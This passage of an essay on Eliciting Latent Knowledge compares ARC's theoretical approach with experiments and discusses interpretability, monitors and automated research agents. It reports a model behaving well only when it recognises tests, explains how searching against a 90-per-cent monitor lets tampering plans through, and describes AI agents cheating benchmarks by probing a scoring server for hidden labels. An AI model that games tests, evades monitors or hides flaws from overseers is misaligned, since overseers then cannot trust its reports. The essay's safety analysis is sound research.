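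*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, which makes such research easier to repeat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and others as evidence that human Go players have improved by adopting ideas from superhuman programs.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation in words of a move by how well the motif it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked to explain a move, often pointing to superficial features of the board. A method that looks for properties found in one line of play but not in another nearly tripled their average score, and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. However, the score measures whether an explanation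 is useful, not whether it is the engine's reason for the move, so a reporter that made up a good human explanation every time would score well.

### Strange proofs and questions with no answer key

Some of the new mathematics does look alien. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, described one construction in the AI's proof as "some alien craziness". But Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was horribly written, and got a clear statement of one part by asking Astra to combine claims from all over it.

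In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes reading an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems. The proof seemed well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced so much new notation that the researcher thought finding another proof would be easier than understanding this one. A proof can be hard to read without containing any concept that people couldn't learn. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP even end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". We can also learn little from a finished proof about the concepts the model used to find it.

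Mathematics also lacks the SmartVault's difficulty, because a statement that Lean has correctly checked is true, whereas a camera can show a diamond that isn't there. A reporter that only predicts Lean's verdict would therefore pass the proposed experiment, even though the vault's owner doesn't want a reporter that only predicts what the instruments will show.

A closer match to the hard case would be judging whether a formal statement means the same as the ordinary-language claim it is supposed to express. A proof checker can accept a proof of a slightly different statement, so somebody has to notice the difference. Researchers could plant such differences and test whether a reporter reveals them when reviewers miss them.

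Models may also represent checkable facts differently from uncheckable ones. Rewarding a model for proofs that pass a checker gives it a strong incentive to track whether a statement is provable, but it gets no such reward for tracking a fact that nobody will ever verify. A reporter that correctly reports whether statements are provable might therefore fail to report a hidden theft, even if both facts affect what the model does.

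Researchers could approach this gap gradually, starting with questions that a checker can settle in minutes and moving on to ones that need a year of measurements or an expensive investigation. A reporter whose advantage over the expert baseline stayed steady as checking became harder would deserve more trust than one whose advantage shrank. But no experiment can score a reporter's answers to questions that nobody will ever be able to check.

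## Are ideas or experiments the limit?

Because no experiment can score answers that nobody can check, one might conclude that only a new idea could solve ELK. For the worst-case version, the argument goes like this:

1. A solution must work on every plausible predictor.
2. An experiment tests a method only on predictors that somebody has built.
3. There will always be plausible predictors that nobody has built.
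4. So no number of successful experiments can establish that a method is a solution.

If a method works on all of 1,000 models picked at random from a group, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 0.3 per cent of that group. But the calculation doesn't apply to models outside the group, such as one trained in a new way or with a thousand times as much computing power.

This still doesn't show that worst-case ELK is limited by ideas, because experiments that can't establish a solution might help people find one. That conclusion also requires that people make better progress by working on paper than by running experiments, which ARC had practical reasons to believe.

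### Why ARC began on paper

One reason was speed. If it takes two days to find a counterexample and three months to implement a method, a theorist can reject about 30 methods in the time an experimenter needs to test one. But speed helps only if the theorist rejects the right methods. A method that fails on one strange predictor does not solve worst-case ELK, but it might be what developers need if nobody trains that predictor.

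Christiano and colleagues also argue that if their game can be won at all, aiming for a method that works in every plausible case greatly narrows the search. But Christiano thought worst-case ELK was about as likely to be unsolvable as solvable, so there may be no such method to find.

Many machine-learning researchers had told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical alignment work lacks good feedback and has too little connection to real risks. They shared many of these concerns and expected many of the field's questions to turn out subtly mis-posed. They thought their own game was better because they worked only with methods and counterexamples they believed they could make precise, and counted it as a failure when they couldn't. Holden Karnofsky liked the game for a similar reason. He thought alignment theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress", writing down insights that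 only seem important, whereas ARC's researchers expected to produce concrete proposals and counterexamples every day.

The game is a quick way to find out that a method fails, but it is less useful for judging how close anyone is to one that works. By the end of 2021, ARC had rejected many methods and still didn't know whether a fundamental difficulty remained.

Karnofsky considered experiments one of the best ways to find out how hard alignment is, but he also feared that some problems would be very difficult to discover or solve by experiment and iteration alone. ELK looked like one of these problems because an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers wherever people can check. A developer who keeps adjusting a reporter until it passes every test could therefore end up with a human simulator and never know.

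This seems a better reason than speed to start on paper, because the developer needs a theory to suspect that anything is wrong. Christiano and colleagues add that even if theorists never find a worst-case solution, knowing where the best methods could break helps experimenters decide what to measure. The banana test of CCS is an example. However, Karnofsky's worry applies less to experiments that use a sealed answer key and questions experts get wrong, since a simulator of the experts would get those questions wrong too.

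### Which predictors are plausible?

The argument that ideas are the limit depends on which predictors count as plausible. A commenter on *My research methodology* ranked standards for judging an alignment method from lenient to strict. The most lenient requires only that someone can tell a story in which the method works. Stricter standards require that failure is not the most likely outcome, that nobody can think of a plausible failure, or that nobody can think of even a logically and physically possible one. The strictest requires a written argument that the method won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. The commenter pointed out that Christiano's standard could fall at several places on this scale, depending on what "plausible" means.

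Christiano replied that he didn't need to draw a firm line. The most plausible remaining failure could become less and less plausible, until it was obviously not going to happen.

If plausibility comes in degrees, experiments can reduce it. Christiano throws out stories that contradict what he knows about the world, and sometimes adopts an explicit assumption and throws out the stories that violate it. Experiments could support such an assumption. For instance, many of the counterexamples in ARC's contest assume that a direct translator can be far longer than a human simulator. Imagine that researchers find the shortest honest reporter they can for predictors of three sizes:

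| Parameters in the predictor | Weights in the honest reporter (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 12,000 |
| 100 billion | 14,000 |

If each tenfold increase in the predictor's parameters keeps adding 2,000 weights to the reporter, a predictor with 100 trillion parameters would need a reporter with only 20,000 weights. A breaker who assumed a translator with billions of weights would then have to explain why the trend should end. Christiano wrote that he would be thrilled if an alignment method came to depend on measurable quantities like this.

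The ELK report's rule is stricter, because any logically and physically possible predictor counts, however unlikely. Under that rule the measurements don't exclude any predictor, since a trend can always end. So whether experiments can help with worst-case ELK by ruling out predictors depends on which of these two standards applies, and Christiano used both in the same year.

Experimenters can also build unusual predictors on purpose, as they did with quirky models, instead of relying on those that ordinary training produces. For example, they could write a small predictor that uses a Bayes net, train reporters on it, and see whether they get the direct translator or the human simulator. If they got the simulator, they would have observed the failure that the breaker describes. The breaker would have to say what else must be true for the method to fail if they kept getting the translator.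 Experimenters can't build a predictor much more capable than today's, though today's already contain some knowledge that experts lack.

### Running out of counterexamples

A theorist working as ARC did in 2021 accepts a method when people have tried hard to think of a plausible failure and can't. That evidence is finite too, because people can miss a failure for a long time. Even the two-line proof against CCS took a year to appear. ARC's researchers had thought about ELK for months before the contest, but the entries still led them to add a new pessimistic assumption to their list.

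Experiments and searches for counterexamples have different weaknesses as evidence. When experimenters test a random sample of models, they can calculate how often a method is likely to fail on similar ones. If a hundred people spend a year looking for a counterexample without finding one, nobody can calculate a similar failure rate, because their ideas are not a random sample and they may all overlook the same possibility. But they look where the method seems weakest, and a single counterexample can apply to a very wide range of predictors that nobody has built.

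Neither experiments nor a failure to imagine counterexamples can establish that a solution works in the worst case. A proof could, but it would need formal definitions of the problem's main terms. One attraction of ARC's later work on estimators is that researchers can state precisely what a method has to achieve.

Christiano had conceded much of this in *My research methodology*, before ARC published its report on ELK. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that "empirical work is all that matters". He concluded that people couldn't wait for theory and should do both kinds of work in parallel. Experiments might reveal problems that nobody had thought of, or facts that make alignment easier, and he wanted to know about either as soon as possible. Teams also needed practice at making alignment methods work on real systems.

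Even a method that held up in theory would need measurements. A theorist might show that it increases the cost of training by some limited factor, for example, but developers would want to know whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. Christiano expected people to eventually invest orders of magnitude more in applied work than in theory, even if theorists found a very good method.

These remarks were about alignment in general, and Christiano still chose to begin with theory. But they don't fit the view that experiments would add little until someone has the right idea. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that theory will contribute nothing important has good reason both to work on theory and to want other people to run experiments.

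### The case for experiments

The argument for experiments begins from average-case ELK:

1. A solution only has to work on the models people build.
2. Those models have regularities that nobody can work out on paper.
3. A method may rely on such a regularity, and people need experiments to find it and to check that it holds.
4. Existing methods still need many of these tests.

In December 2022, Burns argued that using incidental properties of deep learning would be very helpful, and possibly necessary. These are properties that trained networks happen to have even though nothing guarantees them, such as representing a review's sentiment as a direction in their activations. Burns worried that much theoretical alignment work was either ungrounded or intractable, and that much experimental work avoided the central difficulty because its methods wouldn't carry over to superhuman models.

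Experimenters have since found many such regularities, including general truth directions, and have refuted some assumptions about them, such as the one behind CCS. It is harder to know whether a regularity will last, because a linear probe that reads the truth from today's models may fail on a later model that stores its knowledge differently.

Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected "phase shifts", sudden changes in how AI systems represent information, and thought they would break methods developed in the laboratory. One of his examples was a model that can take notes on the internet. Interpretability tools are used to look for a model's knowledge inside its network, but some of this model's knowledge might be in its notes.

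Christiano, who had defended worst-case theory a year earlier, disagreed that feedback was so hard to get. If a method requires people to understand a model's internals, he argued, they can test that understanding on models that aren't yet dangerous. They can also look for methods with no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic. He asked whether Alfour expected AIs to gain the ability to evade interpretability tools at around the same time as a catastrophe. Alfour replied that he expected this ability to cause the catastrophe.

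Researchers could test part of this disagreement now by giving a model a notepad and checking whether a probe that worked before still detects the model's knowledge. The timing is harder to test, because a method that works on many safe models could still fail on the first dangerous one.

More testing is probably not what existing methods need most, either. More training data and a larger probe did help Hollinsworth and colleagues detect trained lies. But repeating the same tests on unsupervised truth probes would probably add little, because these probes keep finding whatever feature is most prominent.

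### Telling a good method from a bad one

In 2022, Burns thought the bottleneck for both superhuman knowledge and deliberate lies was the lack of a good evaluation set-up, meaning a test in which success would show that the method does what people want.

CCS closed only part of the gap in accuracy between a model's direct answers and a probe trained with labels. Christiano replied that this looks like a negative result if the labelled probe gives the model's honest answers, because CCS then missed much of what the model knew. But the labels probably also taught the probe what the task was, such as what counts as a positive review, in which case CCS may have missed much less. The accuracy figures fit both readings, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

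This can hold back a field. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposed methods produce honest reporters and the other 95 produce human simulators. The available test passes all 5 honest reporters and 76 of the simulators.

| Change | Methods that pass | Honest ones among them | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 5 | 6% |
| Twice as many methods | 162 | 10 | 6% |
| Run the same test again | 81 | 5 | 6% |
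| A test that only 10 simulators pass | 15 | 5 | 33% |

Only 5 per cent of all the methods were honest, so the original test was almost useless. Running it again doesn't help, because a simulator that passed once will pass again. Doubling the number of methods produces more honest reporters, but nobody can pick them out. Of the three changes, only the better test makes much difference.

A shortage of good tests is a shortage of ideas in the sense that somebody has to invent the tests. But the missing idea is about how to measure honesty, whereas ARC was looking for a way to train it. Researchers also need experiments to find out whether a new test is any good, as Cooney and colleagues' checks on earlier model organisms showed.

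Theorists have a similar difficulty, since the judges of ARC's contest could rely only on their own judgement to decide whether a counterexample defeated a proposal.

### Interpretability researchers change their goal

Interpretability researchers have argued about a very similar choice. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why a Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now chooses a larger aim, such as finding hidden goals in future AI systems, and measures its progress with a *proxy task* on current models. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

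Their two main reasons were that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when people are testing them, and that progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing. They had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They judged these tools largely by how accurately the features could reconstruct the activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features were useful.

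The researchers learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had predicted that a probe using sparse autoencoder features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of data, and it mostly didn't. They decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, though they still think the tools are useful for finding things nobody was looking for. They had plenty of experiments in this case, but their measure of success held them back because it didn't show whether the tools helped. That supports Burns's complaint about evaluation more than it supports running more experiments.

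Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests was 0 per cent, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction representing being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They got this result without understanding most of what the model was doing. The direction could also have contained something that causes bad behaviour, which Google DeepMind thinks is unlikely here but important to check.

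The authors warn that researchers can become too good at a proxy task. A lie detector that only flags when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a test full of such cases, yet miss a model that deceives strategically. When the best available proxy is very poor, the authors usually prefer to wait for more capable models. ARC feared that people might urgently need the answer by then.

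They also suggest a way to imitate today the hard case of an AI whose outputs people can't judge. Researchers could agree not to look at a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. This would give ELK researchers another evaluation set-up, with an answer key they could check afterwards. However, a current model's concepts may still be close to human ones.

In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubted that researchers should choose projects by their expected benefits. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The critic also complained that much of AI safety seemed to have given up on solving misalignment, but later said this was aimed mainly at other parts of the field. Someone replied that some people do think small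 improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress in the world happens that way.

The DeepMind researchers had anticipated the point about breakthroughs. They agree that curiosity sometimes leads to discoveries that a focused project would miss, and that some of the field should follow it. They disagree among themselves about how much of the field should, but they think too many researchers already work this way because they enjoy it.

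Four days later, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team published a personal defence of the older goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. It argues that the better people understand why a method works, the more likely it is to keep working on future models, or at least to give a warning before it fails. The author also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, the best explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen *attention heads*, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. By training models to use fewer connections, the author's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures the author can think of.

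One commenter on that post thought full understanding was unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that heuristic arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic, partly because of *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network make up for a part that researchers disable. This objection is also relevant to ARC, which hopes to explain everything a network computes without a strict proof.

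Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that this is partly because people increasingly need to investigate why real models have misbehaved. The change was partly a response to that practical need, so it doesn't show that complete understanding is impossible. ARC, meanwhile, has made its goal more ambitious.

### Facts and standards

Some of these disagreements are about how AI systems work or will work. Others are about how much reliability people should demand.

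| Disagreement | What it is about | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will more capable models still represent truth in a simple way? | Facts | Testing probes on each new generation of models |
| Will representations change just when failure becomes catastrophic? | Facts | Experiments on safe models, but only in part |
| Can people explain a trained network well enough to guarantee anything about it? | Facts | A successful explanation, while failed attempts would leave it open |
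| Does it matter if a method fails on a predictor that nobody will build? | The standard | A decision about what the method is for |
| Is a monitor that catches most problems good enough? | Both | Evidence about how hard AI systems will search for plans it misses |

Christiano thinks the right standard depends on what people are building. If he were asked whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his first reaction would be "why would that be possible?" But he thinks careful programmers should be able to ensure that opening a malicious compressed file doesn't let an attacker record your keystrokes, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He sees an AI that turns against its developers as more like the software failure. Another commenter objected that people at least know how to design a bridge that stays up, while nobody can yet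 do the equivalent for advanced AI.

Many people who reject ARC's approach disagree with it about facts rather than holding a lower standard. Christiano and colleagues say that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to believe either that ELK will prove easy in practice or that people can manage for long enough with weaker AIs whose work humans can check piece by piece. They had met nobody who expected ELK to be a real problem in practice and was content to leave it unsolved. Experiments could provide evidence for or against either of the optimists' beliefs.

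Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the DeepMind team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, reports an average-case standard, by which detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. In the same interview, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" that some people want from interpretability. By contrast, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives a guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs as an example of what ambitious work might achieve, and sees no equivalent for the pragmatic approach.

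A 90 per cent detection rate may not be enough if the AI can search for plans that escape detection. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the plans that would tamper with the SmartVault's cameras, and its misses are independent of one another. If the AI comes up with a single tampering plan, the owner will probably find out. But if it searches through 50 such plans and drops the ones the monitor flags, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent.

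A monitor that is reliable on average can therefore fail almost every time when a system searches for the monitor's mistakes. Training a model against the monitor has a similar effect, because it rewards the model for hiding what the monitor is meant to detect. If developers use a monitor only to investigate a model's behaviour, and neither search nor training selects for plans that get past it, an average-case method may be enough. If they let a capable system optimise against the monitor, they need a method with much closer to a worst-case guarantee, even if they care only about the models they build.

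## Would cheap AI labour relieve either limit?

AI agents can now propose training methods, write the code and run the experiments for a few dollars an hour. If ELK research is short of labour, they could soon supply it. But an agent that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one that scores highest is also searching for mistakes in the scoring test, much as a capable AI might search for plans that get past the SmartVault's monitor. Cheap labour therefore helps most where a method can't easily get a high score without doing what people want.

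### Nine agents and one score

The clearest trial used weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to do this. The agents shared results on a forum and had no access to the correct labels. They submitted the strong model's predictions to a server, which returned the share of the performance gap that the model had recovered.

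In the main task, the student had to choose the better of two chat replies. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The difference is large even allowing for the agents' freedom to invent new methods.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, uses CCS. It trains a CCS probe on the student's activations and interprets the probe's output in whichever of the two directions agrees more often with the teacher. It then makes examples on which the probe and the teacher agree count for more in training. Finally, it tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. CCS worked well here as a check on the teacher's labels,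 although it had failed to single out truth.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method, applied to new tasks, scored 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78.

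The transfer results are a better guide than the 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so tuned their methods to the test. The main task is also a poor test of ELK, because its answer key largely records which replies people preferred, and a perfect human simulator would therefore score perfectly. Judging code is closer to ELK, since a program can fail even if everyone thinks it works.

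### How the agents cheated

On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

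The last trick would defeat an ELK test with a sealed answer key. If the key covers 200 mathematical statements and an agent sees its exact score after every submission, it can recover the whole key in 201 submissions by submitting a baseline and then changing one answer at a time. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions prevented such tricks only when the cap was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. An ELK test might therefore have to score each finished method only once. Agents would then lose the quick feedback that made them productive and would have to practise on other questions.

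*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a design that is harder to game. Agents tried to train ten faults, including sycophancy and deception, out of small language models. For each fault, they had to improve on three to five different tests at once, and a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The researchers kept a further test secret, and the agents' top method improved the model's score on it for all ten faults. When agents worked against only one test, the gains didn't carry over.

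The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution that the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often rerunning an unchanged method to try for a better score.

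Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference in that study. In the weak-to-strong study, however, agents did much better when each had its own vague starting direction. Without one, they soon settled on a few similar approaches, as the human entrants in ARC's contest had. Cheap AI labour can supply many ideas, but someone may have to push the agents to try different approaches.

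Chen and colleagues contrast their ten faults with ELK, which they call hard to supervise. They count a model as deceptive if, under pressure, it says something it knows to be false. This is close to the problem ELK addresses, but a benchmark can score such a lie only if the testers can establish what the model knows.

Both teams expect people to spend more of their time choosing and building tests. Wen and colleagues write that the bottleneck is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". In 2022, Burns had already named the lack of a good evaluation set-up as ELK's bottleneck, so cheap agents would make that lack more obvious.

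### Proving a theorem and finding the right one

The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson reported in November 2026 settled a conjecture that mathematicians had stated precisely decades earlier. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) calls mathematics an exceptional case where the gap between what people want and what training rewards can disappear. Once people have specified the statement to be proved, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it looks.

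Worst-case ELK has no agreed formal statement to give to such a system. The definition by Friedl and colleagues comes closest, and it requires a training strategy that produces a capable and honest system. An AI could look for strategies that meet this definition, or prove that a given class of strategies never will. But the definition leaves out ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. A proof checker can't settle that. Somebody has to propose a definition, and other people have to judge whether it captures what they meant by honesty.

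Work on estimators at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows how much more labour a problem can use once researchers have restated it. Writing for ARC in June 2026, Winer called this research "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the estimators to transformers, another could work on Turing machines (a simple mathematical model of a computer), and a third could take a problem from condensed-matter physics. Each would have a separate problem and a clear measure of success: whether the estimate beats sampling in the same running time. AI agents could do this work too. ARC's original game had no such measure. Christiano answered proposals on ARC's blog with counterexamples "that I think would break" them, and readers could only agree or disagree.

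The new measure still doesn't test whether the estimate is mechanistic, which is also required. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and Neyman and colleagues call their matching sampling principle only a "semi-formalization". Winer's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour also applies to a model's parts, and even to very complicated objects calculated from the model. Otherwise, someone could build such an object by permitted steps and then sample it instead of the model.

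An agent rewarded only for accuracy might well find that loophole. Clever sampling has already beaten a method based on ARC's ideas at estimating rare outputs, so a good score wouldn't prove that an estimator is mechanistic. People would have to inspect the entries, at least until someone finds a definition of "mechanistic" that a program can check.

### Research that people can judge only by thinking

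Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why this kind of judgement could be hard to automate. People can judge some research by whether it improves a metric, and ordinary science by testing its claims. With conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record at this, because disagreements in fields like philosophy and politics last so long. Conceptual alignment research could therefore be hard to evaluate even if the AI that produced it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

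Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He suggests that people could first automate the alignment research they can test, then use the resulting AI labour to run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating the rest.

One commenter replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. Suppose two experiments on how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical give 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating them won't help if one is measuring something else, and somebody has to think of that possibility. Carlsmith answered that people could test the idea once someone had suggested it, so it would still count as ordinary science.

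For ELK, that answer works only part of the time. The same kind of thought is behind the suspicion that a probe detects what people say rather than what is true. Experimenters can test this suspicion on questions where experts turn out to be wrong, but not on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer.

Another commenter worried that an AI trained to evaluate alignment research might learn to recognise what looks good to people, and noted the similarity to ELK. Such an AI would do well wherever people could check it. Carlsmith's plan to extend evaluation from easy to hard work could therefore run into the problem that ELK researchers are trying to solve.

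*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that research done by AI agents may contain errors that are harder to spot than human ones. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so ten papers that seem to support one another could all rest on one false assumption. Physicists gave up their belief in the aether, a medium that light supposedly travelled through, because later experiments exposed the error, but with a powerful AI the first clear sign of an error might be a catastrophe.

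Language models already judge research that nobody has carried out. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 takes the role of an alignment expert and scores another model's 1,000-word plans for a first experiment. Such scores could save researchers a lot of reading, but they are only the judge's opinion of a plan.

### An AI as builder and breaker

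An AI could in principle play both sides of ARC's game, proposing training methods and looking for counterexamples. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which language models defined everyday concepts. One copy of a model gives a counterexample to a definition, another revises the definition, and the process repeats. For example, a model's counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it.

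Five people and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same 60 counterexamples. The people accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. Opus disagreed with an individual rater 108 times, and in 96 of those it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. If Opus had refereed ARC's contest, it might have rejected good proposals because of bad counterexamples.

A longer run of 50 rounds alternated between three other models. By Opus's generous standard, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent. That would look like progress in ARC's game, but by Opus's own ratings the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after the second round, though they grew from 11 words to 95, mostly by adding special cases. These models are well behind today's, and the human raters often disagreed with each other, so a current model might do much better. Still, the builder hasn't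 necessarily succeeded when the breaker runs out of valid counterexamples.

If a breaker doesn't object to a proposal, how strongly that suggests the proposal is sound depends on how often the breaker misses flaws. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals have a fatal flaw, the other 10 are sound, and the breaker never objects to a sound one.

| Share of flaws the breaker finds | Flawed proposals it passes | Sound proposals it passes | Share of passed proposals that are flawed |
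|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

If ten breakers each missed half the flaws independently, all ten would miss only about one flaw in 1,000. But ten copies of one model might all miss the same half.

Researchers could estimate the miss rate by planting flaws in proposals. They would need new flaws, because a model may have read ARC's counterexamples in training. They can also only plant flaws they understand, and planted secrets have the same limitation.

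The breaker may also find a flaw and not mention it. *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* considers a superhuman model that knows of a subtle flaw in a plan or argument and knows that people would overlook it. Asking this model for criticisms may not reveal the flaw. Even without any plotting by the model, training on human approval could teach it to raise only objections that people recognise. To find out whether a model that reports no flaw knows of one, people would have to elicit its latent knowledge, which is the problem they wanted it to help solve. The post proposes searching for an altered version of the plan that changes whatever underlies the flaw. A person who compares the two versions might then notice the discrepancy without the model pointing it out.

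A formal version of the game would remove much of this difficulty. The AI could prove that no counterexample exists, and a proof checker could verify the proof whether or not the AI was honest. People would still have to decide whether the formal game was the right one.

| Part of the work | What can check the result | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a method's score on an ELK test | A sealed answer key | Whether a dishonest reporter could score as well |
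| Proving a theorem about ELK | A proof checker | Whether the definitions fit the real problem |
| Building an estimator for a new kind of network | Its error compared with sampling | Whether it is mechanistic |
| Finding a counterexample in ARC's informal game | Nothing mechanical | Whether it is plausible and the model really knows better |
| Finding no counterexample in that game | Planted flaws, in part | Whether the breaker missed or withheld one |

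Cheap agents can do much of the work in the first three rows, but in the last two they would mostly give people more arguments to judge.
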